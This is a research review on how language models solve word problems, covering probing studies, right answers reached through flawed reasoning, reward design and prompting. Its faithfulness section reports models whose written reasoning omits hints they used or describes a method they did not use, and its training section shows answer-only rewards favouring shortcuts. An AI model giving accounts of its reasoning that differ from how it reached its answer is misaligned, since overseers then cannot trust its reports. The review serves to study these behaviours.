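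Tang and colleagues conclude that CodeLlama 13B collects the relevant facts once it reads which box the question is about, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. With a running record, probes on the last token should have been able to find every object. They located fewer than 30% of the objects mentioned in the text, where guessing would get about 12%. When the probes only had to tell whether an object was in the box in question, they were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

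They also found that the network handles removal crudely, by adding a tag to the removed object that suppresses its name everywhere. This should cause errors when, for example, someone takes an apple out of one box while another box still contains an apple. The researchers confirmed several of the failures expected from the tag and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

This is good evidence against the idea that these models build a complete situation model while reading and use it afterwards, but weaker evidence against situation models in general. A person might also remember only part of a story about seven boxes and look back when asked about Box 1. A simple probe can also miss information that the network stores in another form.

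Networks can learn to represent a whole situation in some settings. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks trained on lists of Othello moves developed an internal representation of the board. It also found that small language models can outperform people at keeping track of things in stories. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests whether models give the right location for an object that someone has moved. But good answers don't reveal how a model keeps track, and Tang and colleagues show that a model can answer such questions without a running record.

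Nobody seems to have done the experiment that would best settle the matter for word problems. Researchers could look for activations that represent whether a material can be joined back together, change them while a model works on the planks problem, and then ask several questions about the same story:

| Question | If the pieces can't be joined | If they can |
|---|---|---|
| How many 1-metre planks can Steve make? | 8 | 10 |
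| How much wood is left over? | 2 metres | none |
| Can he make a single 3-metre plank? | no | yes |

If one change to the activations altered all three answers in this way, the network would have a representation of the situation that it uses for different purposes. If only the first answer changed, the researchers would have found a switch between two formulas. They would also need to test materials and stories the model is unlikely to have seen.

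## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Anyone can read what a model writes, while reading its activations takes special tools and an open-weight model. But a chain of thought or a one-sentence explanation may not show how the model reached its answer, even if it seems to. A model can write bad reasoning and still give the right answer, or write good reasoning and give the wrong one.

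| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | GPT-5 recommends driving because the car has to be at the car wash | A solver works out that each plank gives two pieces, calculates 4 × 2 = 8, then enters 10 |
| Unsound reasoning | Perplexity's Sonar recommends driving because walking burns calories | Most models recommend walking because 50 metres is a short distance |

A model can reason soundly and still give a wrong answer if it slips at the very end. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models' errors into classes, one of which covers reaching the correct conclusion and then outputting a different value.

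In Wunderlich's first run of the car wash test, Sonar and Sonar Pro both chose "drive", which is right, but their reasoning left out the fact that the car has to be at the car wash. They cited studies by the EPA, the American environmental agency, and argued that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving because it takes energy to produce food to replace the calories burned. Even if that were true, it would apply equally to a trip to a coffee shop, where the car isn't needed.

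The flaw is usually less dramatic. In a problem from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago, and the solver must find how many more hours she needs to finish. A model correctly wrote that 120 pages remain, but then wrote that she read 60 − 90 = −30 pages an hour ago. It divided 120 by 30 and got 4 hours, the right answer. A strict reader would call this unsound, because nobody can read −30 pages and the model drops the minus sign without explanation, while a lenient reader would say that the model had Jo's speed right and wrote the subtraction backwards.

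### How much does a right answer prove?

Suppose a model reasons soundly in 60% of its responses, and these are always right. How much a right answer proves then depends on how often an unsound route also leads to it. If s is the share of sound responses and g is the chance that an unsound response is right, then

P(sound | right) = s / (s + (1 − s) × g)

Out of 100 responses, 60 are sound and 40 are not. The table shows three cases.

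| What the unsound route does | g | Right answers | P(sound given right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two options at random | 0.5 | 60 + 20 | 0.75 |
| Hits on the right number by luck | 0.01 | 60 + 0.4 | 0.99 |
| Takes the shortcut on a standard problem | 1 | 60 + 40 | 0.60 |

In the last case, the right answer is not evidence, because seeing it leaves the probability at 0.60. Asking for a number instead of offering two options protects against guessing but not against the shortcut.

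If a problem counts as solved when any one attempt is right, giving the model many attempts makes a right answer weaker evidence of sound reasoning. A method that gives the right answer 1% of the time will do so at least once in 64 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions step by step and found that this way of scoring was especially vulnerable to right answers with flawed reasoning.

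### Why do the studies disagree?

Some researchers find almost no right answers with bad reasoning, while others find that such answers make up half of the total. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that the rate was low on one task and high on another. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it was "extremely low" for every model. In the other task, a model had to choose the better of two responses to a user's request and explain its choice. The explanation was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small model's. In one example, a model chose the right response about the causes of the French Revolution because it was better structured. The model called both responses factually correct, although the rejected one contained errors.

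The researchers' explanation is that a choice between two options is easy to guess, unlike a mathematical answer. Their published figures allow a rough check. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 82.1% of the time. Out of every 100 choices, about 18 were wrong and about 21 were right but had a flawed explanation. If all the wrong choices also had flawed explanations, as the researchers found nearly all did, then 21 of the 39 choices with flawed explanations were right, or 54%. The same calculation gives 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing, as in the first row of the table above.

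However, these rates may be too high. An explanation counted as flawed if it overlapped too little with what a human critic had written, so a good explanation could be counted as flawed if it gave a reason the critic hadn't mentioned.

Guessing doesn't explain the high rates that other researchers found on problems with many possible answers:

- Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, trained a model to check reasoning, and used it on about 674,000 solutions from a training collection whose makers had checked only the final answers.
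- Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, had 18 experts assess solutions to college-level problems.
- *ProcessBench* (2024), which is older, relied on human experts to find errors in solutions to mathematics problems, including two sets of olympiad difficulty.
- Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, examined how three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters solved GSM8K problems.

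| Problems | Who judged the reasoning | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reference solutions | "extremely low" |
| Training collection | A trained model; experts reviewed 50 of the solutions it flagged | about 7% or more |
| College science and engineering | 18 experts | 17% or more |
| Two olympiad-level sets | Human experts | 32% and 52% |
| GSM8K | Three language models | 44% to 63% |

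The figure for college problems is a lower limit on how often right answers have flawed reasoning, because the researchers report such answers as a share of all responses, including wrong ones. Their collection also contains only solutions that were hard to judge, meaning that a checking model changed its verdict on them across eight trials. If the 17% comes from that selection, it is weak evidence about ordinary solutions.

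Difficulty explains part of the variation. Human experts found more right answers with flawed reasoning in the olympiad problems than in the easier sets, perhaps because a model that can't complete a proof can still work out what the answer probably is. But the highest rates in the table come from GSM8K, the easiest set, and they have more to do with how Advani defines a flaw than with difficulty.

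Advani had the three judges score each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a ten-step solution with two wrong steps scores 0.8 and does not. The cutoff is therefore stricter for short solutions, and most GSM8K problems take only a few steps.

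A rough calculation also gives reason to doubt that most of these flaws affected the answer. On GSM8K, an average of 55% of the three models' correct solutions contained flawed reasoning. Suppose the models solved 80% of the problems. Then out of 100 solutions, 44 would be right with flawed reasoning and 20 would be wrong, so at least 44 of 64 flawed solutions, or 69%, would reach the right answer. Luck can't explain that rate when the answer could be almost any number. Either the flaws were mostly harmless, or the models had another way of getting the answer, such as the shortcut.

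Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained versions of an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. One version, rewarded only for right answers on GSM8K, solved 54% of the 1,319 test problems, and 40% of its written solutions to 45 selected problems were valid. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 45 problems include a larger share of long ones. Another version, also rewarded for its intermediate steps, had the highest accuracy (64%) but the lowest share of valid solutions (22%). The researchers claim in their abstract that this version reasoned more validly, but their own table shows the opposite.

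### What counts as a flaw?

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 131 cases where a small model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning into six kinds. In the most common kind, with 34 cases, the model applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out that x is zero. In 22 cases it used a bad method that happened to work, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 it tested a few examples and declared a general rule, and in 18 it made an assumption that happened to fit. In 15 the error made no difference, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value. The remaining 21 were "miracle steps", where the right result suddenly appears after steps that don't lead to it.

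The human readers in *Examining False Positives* could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, so they would have passed some solutions that Mang and colleagues count as flawed. More importantly for word problems, few of these kinds of flaw involve the shortcut. A model that fails to rule out x = 0, for example, may still have modelled the situation correctly.

Stronger models make fewer such errors but still make some. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the small model had used flawed reasoning every time it reached the right answer. GPT-5 got 29 of them right, 4 with flawed reasoning, while o4-mini got 25 right, 12 with flawed reasoning. Because the questions were chosen this way, flawed reasoning was probably more common on them than it would be on ordinary competition problems.

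Judges also make mistakes. *PRIME* later tested a set of judges that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had found so few flaws on MATH-500. It was the best of them, but still gave the wrong overall verdict on about 11% of the solutions. It probably made fewer mistakes on MATH-500, because the solutions in *PRIME* were hard cases and on MATH-500 it could compare each solution with a reference.

The low rate on MATH-500 and the higher rates elsewhere can therefore all be roughly right. But even a rate of zero on standard word problems wouldn't rule out the shortcut, because the arithmetic it produces there is correct and a judge would pass it.

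### Valid steps and faithful steps

The judges in these studies assessed validity, which is whether the written steps justify the answer. Faithfulness is whether those steps produced the answer, and a solution can have one without the other.

A model that answers the planks problem with "4 × 2.5 = 10" has written an invalid solution, but probably a faithful one, because the written calculation shows the shortcut the model took.

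In the opposite case, a model gives a valid explanation that doesn't describe how it reached the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal states as it added 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found one path that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 and carry the 1.

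Advani's example of bad reasoning may be a case where the written step doesn't match the calculation. A model has to find 15% of 80, writes that it multiplies 80 by 0.2, and gets 12. Since 80 × 0.2 is 16 and 80 × 0.15 is 12, the simplest explanation is that the model calculated with 0.15 and wrote down 0.2. If so, the calculation was correct and only the written step was wrong, though Advani treats the example as a right answer from the wrong method.

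*GRACE* (2026) uses "faithful" in another sense, to describe a step that agrees with a text supplied to the model. Of the chains of thought with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some of these, the model had used its own knowledge instead of the text, and in others it had corrected itself along the way. The 49.5% corresponds to g in the formula above, the chance that a flawed response is right, and not to the share of right answers that were badly reasoned.

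### How do researchers test faithfulness?

One method is to add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, check whether it does, and then see if the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by solved examples in which the right option was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. In both versions, the explanations gave other reasons for the chosen option and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

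Those models are now outdated, and they weren't reasoning models. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that were in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

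This makes a missing mention weak evidence that the model didn't use a hint. Suppose a model uses a hint on 40% of questions, mentions it in a quarter of those cases, and never mentions a hint it didn't use. If its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the model used it is (0.4 × 0.75) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6), or 33%, only slightly lower than the 40% we would assume without reading the reasoning.

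The result doesn't carry over directly to word problems. A hint supplies the answer, so the model can adopt it without calculating anything, and it may not treat a professor's opinion as part of the solution. When a problem needs several steps of arithmetic that the model can't do all at once, some of the calculation has to happen in the written steps. Cheng and colleagues found that writing out the steps raised accuracy on pure calculations by nearly 59 points.

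Another method is to alter the written steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the steps. The models relied on their written steps much more in some tasks than in others.

Mang and colleagues made a small model answer competition problems without writing any steps, and collected its 64 most probable answers to each. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. In one set, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The rate was 83% for problems where the model's written solution had contained a miracle step, compared with 63% where it had contained other flaws. Mang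 and colleagues think the model had probably memorized some of the answers and jumped to them when its derivation failed.

That would explain miracle steps well, but the experiment shows only that the model could have bypassed the derivation, not that it did so in a particular solution. Having the right number among 64 candidates is also much less than knowing the answer.

Wunderlich's repeated runs happen to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In all ten, Sonar wrote the same essay about food production and the EPA studies as before, but recommended walking instead of driving. If the essay had determined the answer, the answer should have stayed the same. The test required both a choice and a written reason, and if Sonar filled in the choice first, the essay can't have influenced it. Sonar Pro chose to drive in four of its ten runs, each time giving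 the calories as its reason.

In the later Opper poll, Sonar Pro's response mentioned the "AI car wash test" and gave the correct reason for driving. The steps are valid and the answer is right, but the model may have taken both from an article about the test. Without that mention, nothing in the reasoning would have suggested this.

### What can a written solution reveal?

The written solution to a word problem at least shows which numbers and operations the solver wrote down. One example from Palandye and colleagues involves buying crepe paper to go around a 20-by-15-foot rectangle. The right answer is the perimeter, 2 × (20 + 15) = 70 feet, but the version of the model trained only on right answers multiplied the two numbers and got 300 square feet. A reader can see that the model calculated an area, which nothing in the story calls for.

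A reader can also look for where the solution uses each condition in the problem. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* counts 185 errors in understanding the problem, of which 53 consisted of ignoring a stated condition and 31 of adding one that wasn't there. Added conditions can also appear in solutions with right answers. When experts reviewed 50 of the solutions that the model in *OPV* had flagged, they found false added conditions in 9. o3-mini's assumption that a dish costs the same at every restaurant was easy to spot because the model wrote it down.

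In the planks problem, a line such as "each plank gives two pieces and half a metre is left over" is good evidence that the model didn't use the shortcut, which doesn't require that step. The line "4 × 2.5 = 10" is good evidence that it did. When the planks are 3 metres long, the shortcut and modelling the situation can both produce "4 × 3 = 12", so that line can't show which one the model used.

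People can use a fact without writing it down. Those who solve the planks problem, for example, don't usually write that wood can't be rejoined. Mentioning a fact also doesn't guarantee that it affected the answer, since some models in SaliTrap noticed the traps and complied anyway.

To find out whether an answer depends on a line of the written reasoning, a researcher can change the line. Suppose a model has written "each plank gives two pieces". The researcher replaces "two" with "three" and lets the model continue. If it now answers 12, the answer depends on that line. If it still answers 8 without commenting on the change, the 8 came from somewhere else, perhaps from memory. Even an answer of 12 would not show why the model originally wrote "two". It may have worked out that the offcuts are useless, or it may have read a solution to Steve's problem.

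## What makes the shortcut more or less frequent?

Developers often train language models on word problems by rewarding correct final answers, which could encourage the shortcut.

Suppose 95% of the training problems are standard, about the share that Strohmaier and colleagues found in GSM8K, and 5% are problematic. The shortcut solves every standard problem and no problematic one, so it earns the reward 95% of the time. The model can also try to form a situation model, but it isn't fully reliable at this and solves only 93% of either kind of problem. If it takes the shortcut with probability p, its average reward is

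R = 0.95 × p + 0.93 × (1 − p) = 0.93 + 0.02 × p

This is highest when p = 1, so training pushes the model towards always taking the shortcut, even though it will then fail every problematic problem.

On a standard problem, the shortcut earns 0.07 more on average than the attempt at a situation model, and on a problematic problem it earns 0.93 less. One problematic problem therefore outweighs 13 standard ones. In a set of 950 standard and 50 problematic problems, the shortcut still earns more overall, because it gains 950 × 0.07 = 66.5 on the standard problems and loses 50 × 0.93 = 46.5 on the problematic ones. Adding 22 problematic problems would reverse this, since 72 × 0.93 is about 67. The attempt would also earn more on the original set if it succeeded 96% of the time instead of 93%.

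In real training, a model can learn to take the shortcut on some problems and not on others. With these figures, a model that did so perfectly would be right 99.65% of the time. But to recognise the planks problem as problematic, it has to notice the offcuts or rely on a cue such as the word "planks". If every added problem about dividing up a material requires rounding down, the model may start rounding down for water too. Adding problems in matched pairs, one about planks and one about bottles, would make that cue useless.

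Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would train copies of one model on sets that differ only in their share of problematic problems. The nearest evidence comes from training on problems with distractors. In their 2025 study of irrelevant context, Yang, Huang and colleagues trained models on artificially generated problems with strong distractors. The models improved both on problems like those in training and on problems outside that range. This fits the result of Ye and colleagues, whose small network learned to leave out unnecessary quantities after training on data full of them.

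Such training teaches a model that a number in the text may be irrelevant. It can't teach that sawn wood stays sawn, so there is little reason to expect it to help with the planks. It could also lead a model to ignore numbers that matter, such as the five in a problem where Oliver gives away five kiwis. A fair test would therefore include both problems where five kiwis are small and problems where he gives five away.

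### Rewarding the steps

Developers can also reward the written steps instead of the answer. Palandye and colleagues compared the two by training copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with this reward:

R = λ × (share of steps that are correct) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0)

A step counted as correct if its result matched a calculation in the reference solution. Only the steps matter when λ = 1, and only the answer matters when λ = 0. The researchers measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems, but examined written solutions for only 45 of them, and only for some versions.

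| Reward | Accuracy | Valid solutions | Share of steps that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only (λ = 1) | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| λ = 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| λ = 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| λ = 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Answer only (λ = 0) | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |

Rewarding steps gave the best accuracy. The 10-point gap between the first and fifth rows is too large to come from the choice of test problems, but each row comes from a single training run, and a second run might have turned out differently. Of the trained models, the one with λ = 0.1 did worst. Palandye and colleagues suggest that this was because the two rewards conflicted, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

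The label "steps only" is slightly misleading. The last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer, so this reward also depends partly on the answer.

The model trained only on steps wrote valid solutions to 10 of the 45 problems, and the model trained only on answers wrote 18, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixture with λ = 0.9 wrote 27, and that difference probably isn't due to chance. Strangely, the model rewarded only for matching the reference steps matched a smaller share of them than the model never rewarded for it. Hard problems may partly explain this, since a third of the 45 need six or more steps, compared with 11% of the full test set.

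Training that rewarded only the answer raised accuracy by 21 points, while the share of valid solutions fell from 56% to 40%. This would fit with such training encouraging bad reasoning that happens to work, though the fall is only 7 solutions out of 45. Palandye and colleagues say they measured the untrained model's accuracy without a chain of thought, so some of the 21-point gain may come from writing out the steps.

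None of this measures the shortcut, because nearly all GSM8K problems are standard, and on those the shortcut gets the full reward under every version of the formula. Rewards for steps would discourage the shortcut only on problems like the original one, where the reference solution includes the step that each plank gives two pieces.

### Asking the model to check first

Changing a prompt, unlike training, doesn't require access to the model's weights. Wu and colleagues tested three short instructions on two models, using all 1,145 impossible requests in SaliTrap. The first instruction is to check whether the tools, materials and conditions meet the task's real-world requirements, and to stop if they don't. The second is to give a one-sentence verdict on feasibility before anything else. The third is only a warning that the question may contain an impossible premise.

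The last column of the table is 100% minus the other two. It should consist mostly of answers in which the model recognised the problem early but did the planning or calculation anyway.

| Model and instruction | Avoided the trap | Hard fail | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, none | 25.9% | 27.1% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5.1, check requirements | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.2% |
| GLM-5.1, verdict first | 43.8% | 0.2% | 56.0% |
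| GLM-5.1, warning | 47.8% | 5.1% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none | 13.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, check requirements | 42.5% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, verdict first | 32.1% | 1.2% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warning | 34.7% | 12.2% | 53.1% |

These are large improvements. Wu and colleagues report figures that show nearly equal gains for both models, although they write that the gains were largest for the weaker one. Even with the best instruction, GLM-5.1 failed on 43% of the requests and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 57%.

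The instructions nearly eliminated hard fails but reduced compliance much less. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the remaining compliance grew. The verdict-first instruction prevented the most hard fails but was the least effective at getting models to avoid the trap. Wu and colleagues suspect that a rigid format leads models to write a verdict as a formality and then ignore it, though they didn't test this.

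Part of the gain may also come from telling the models what to do after they notice the problem. The first two instructions tell the model to stop, which SaliTrap's strict scoring rewards, so a model could improve its score without understanding the situation any better.

The larger problem is that every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so we can't tell from the figures whether an instruction also makes a model reject possible ones. Wu and colleagues subtract the answers an instruction makes wrong from those it corrects, but they count an answer as made wrong only when the model rejects an impossible request without the instruction and fails to reject it with the instruction.

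### The same kind of prompt on matched pairs

Li and colleagues could detect that side effect because CORE-100 pairs each scenario with a version that lacks its constraint. They tested three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions necessary to achieve the goal, or break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. They also tried asking the model to imagine that the most noticeable thing or place in the question was unavailable, but left this instruction out of the main analysis because it hints at the contrast that the pairs test.

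The table shows how each instruction changed selectivity, or pA − pR.

| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine it unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Li and colleagues planned the twelve comparisons in the first three columns in advance. With twelve independent tests and no real effects, at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level about 46% of the time. The researchers therefore used a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. After the correction, only DeepSeek R1's improvement with the instruction to break down the goal was still significant (0.0032 × 12 = 0.038). GPT-OSS-120B did worse with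 the same instruction, but that difference, which had the second smallest p-value, was no longer significant (0.0102 × 11 = 0.11). So breaking down the goal helped one model slightly and may have harmed another.

Given the uncertainty in the results for Claude Opus 4.6, listing conditions could produce a gain of up to 0.10. The model already respected every constraint that applied, so any gain would have to come from less often applying constraints that didn't.

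As the last column shows, having DeepSeek R1 imagine that the thing or place was unavailable raised its over-application by 31 percentage points but barely changed its accuracy on the constrained versions. A test with only constrained versions would therefore have missed the increase.

GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Listing conditions raised its over-application by about 5 points and its accuracy on constrained versions by only 0.4 points. Li and colleagues say the model was already near its ceiling, but it chose correctly in just 47% of the scenarios like the car wash. Listing conditions barely helped in those scenarios, although a list containing "the car must be there" ought to help most there.

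SaliTrap and CORE-100 therefore disagree partly because only CORE-100 can show whether an instruction does harm. The two models in the SaliTrap experiment also had more room to improve. They avoided 26% and 13% of the traps without help, whereas the four models in CORE-100 already respected at least 87% of the constraints that applied.

### A higher score for the wrong questions

Li and colleagues had earlier tested the instruction to list conditions, using the 500 prompts of the Heuristic Override Benchmark, and it appeared to help. They counted a prompt as solved only if all ten of a model's answers to it were right. With the instruction, GPT-5.4's score rose from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed.

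Llama 4 Scout's overall figure is misleading. The instruction was meant to help with the 142 core questions, where a constraint applies, but the model's score on them fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, a net loss of 14 correct answers. Its score on the 141 versions with the constraint removed rose from 28.4% to 58.2%, a net gain of 42.

Li and colleagues conclude that the instruction made the model worse at noticing constraints. That conclusion may be too strong, because requiring ten right answers out of ten magnifies small changes. If all questions were equally hard, a fall in the chance of a right answer from 96% to 94.5% would lower the score from about 67% to 57%. They don't report how often individual answers were right with the instruction.

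The split also complicates their case against prompting. GPT-5.4 improved both where the constraint applied (from 71.8% to 82.4%) and where it didn't (from 58.9% to 70.9%), as would be expected from a real improvement. This is weak evidence, because the two versions in this benchmark aren't minimal pairs and the scoring is less reliable than in CORE-100. But the instruction may still help GPT-5.4 in some settings, and one difference between the settings is where the model has to put its answer.

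### Reasoning before or after the answer

Heejin Jo's two studies of the car wash question suggest that this matters. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions, with the car wash 100 metres away. The material added to the prompts included STAR, a scheme from job-interview training that takes the model through the situation, task, action and result. It also included a profile of the user, which said that her car was parked in the driveway. The full version added background that a program might look up, such as why the car needed washing.

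| Prompt | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and profile | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, profile and background | 20 of 20 |

STAR added no facts about the car, yet it helped far more than the profile did. Jo attributes this to the model having to write down the task before it chooses an action, which lets the wording of the task influence the choice. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, or in similar terms, in all 17 right answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

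Jo also credits the profile with a gain of 10 points over STAR alone, and the background with another 5. The first gain is a difference of two answers and the second of one, so chance could easily explain both.

The second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, began with a fault in InterviewMate, Jo's software for coaching people in job interviews. The software sometimes recommended walking, even though its prompt contained STAR. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question. With the ten-line prompt containing the role and STAR, the model answered correctly 20 times out of 20, and then 100 times out of 100. With STAR inside InterviewMate's prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one candidate profile and 6 times out of 20 with another.

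Jo blames instructions that make the model give its conclusion first. In a separate trial, the model first answered "Walk". As it then worked through the four parts of STAR, it stated that the car has to be at the car wash, and it ended by recommending driving.

Answering before reasoning could plausibly make the shortcut more frequent, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that order. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate, keep most answers to 30–60 words and use exact figures from the candidate's background. Jo quotes two instructions as causes, "Lead with specifics" and "Point first". The second doesn't appear in the full prompt in the appendix, and the first is an instruction to give concrete details, not to answer before reasoning. Moving or deleting one instruction at a time would show which of them matters.

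The two studies have other gaps. Jo didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so we don't know how much of its perfect score was due to STAR. The model also answered with its private reasoning before replying switched off. With it on, an instruction to answer first would probably do less harm. No version of the question made walking the right answer, so the perfect score doesn't rule out a general preference for driving.

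If order matters, it may also have weakened the prompts in CORE-100. Models had to put their choice on the first line of the response, so a model that doesn't reason privately would have had to choose before listing any conditions. The Heuristic Override Benchmark let models answer in their own words, and there the same instruction seemed to help GPT-5.4. Repeating the CORE-100 experiment with the choice on the last line would be an easy way to test this.

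### Rewording the problem

Another approach changes the problem's wording rather than the instructions. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, give an example about a dragon that breathes fire on anything within 1,000 feet. Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far when she holds a gemstone. If she holds the gemstone, how far outside the reach of the flames can she stand and still hit the dragon? A model answered 3 × 400 = 1,200 feet, which is the length of the throw. The right answer is 1,200 − 1,000 = 200 feet, and the model gave it when the same problem was rewritten in shorter, simpler sentences.

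The researchers tested five open models. For each question a model got wrong, they found a question with similar grammatical structure that the model had answered correctly. A language model then rewrote the failed question to resemble the successful one, and the researchers gave the new version to the original model. Accuracy gains on GSM8K ranged from 4.3 points for Qwen 7B to 11.7 points for Granite 7B.

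These gains probably overstate the effect of rewording, because the researchers reworded only the questions that a model had failed. They therefore couldn't detect cases where rewording would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. A model whose answers vary from run to run would also correct some of its failures if it were asked the same question again without rewording. Even so, rewording corrected only 13% to 32% of failures, depending on the model.

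Williamson and colleagues attribute the failures to complicated grammar. On GSM8K, failed questions scored 3 to 5 points higher on their measure of complexity than solved questions, which averaged about 23. They describe the measure as independent of length, but one of its three terms is the total number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, and this term makes up most of the score. Longer questions often need more steps, so they may be harder for reasons unrelated to grammar.

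Rewording a problem helps a model translate the sentences, which is the first stage of solving it, and perhaps helps it fit them together. Rewording can remove a confusing clause or move two related numbers closer. But a faithful rewording of the planks problem doesn't mention that offcuts can't be joined. If the new version does mention it, whoever rewrote the problem has already done the hard part. Stating the missing fact helps models that tend to overlook it, as Li and colleagues found when they added the weight of the couch.

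### Writing the model down

A more ambitious method is to have the solver translate the story into a formal description before calculating. *World Models for Math Story Problems* (Opedal, Stoehr and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, MathWorld. It represents a story as a graph in which containers hold quantities and links between them stand for relations such as transfers and comparisons. Jack's 8 pens and Mary's 5 would be two containers, and Jack's gift of 3 would be a transfer between them. A program can then work out how many pens either of them has.

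More recent work often uses equations or short computer programs instead, like the equations that Chung and Toshniwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write. These describe the calculation more than the situation, but they also let a computer do the arithmetic, which removes slips in the last stage, executing the plan. This would have prevented the most common kind of error that Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga found in problems with four-digit numbers.

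A calculator can't correct a wrongly chosen operation, because it receives the operation and not the story. For the planks, a model could write either of these two programs:

- total length = 4 × 2.5, then pieces = total length / 1
- pieces per plank = floor(2.5 / 1), then pieces = 4 × pieces per plank

Both programs run without error. The first returns 10 and the second returns 8, and each result is correct for its program. This may be why a computer made so little difference in Chung and Toshniwal's study when the equations used ordinary numbers.

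Writing the model down makes a wrong choice easier to catch. The first program treats the wood as one continuous length of 10 metres, and a reader can see that assumption in its first line. A second question about the same description, such as how much wood is left over, could also expose the assumption, because the program would calculate zero.
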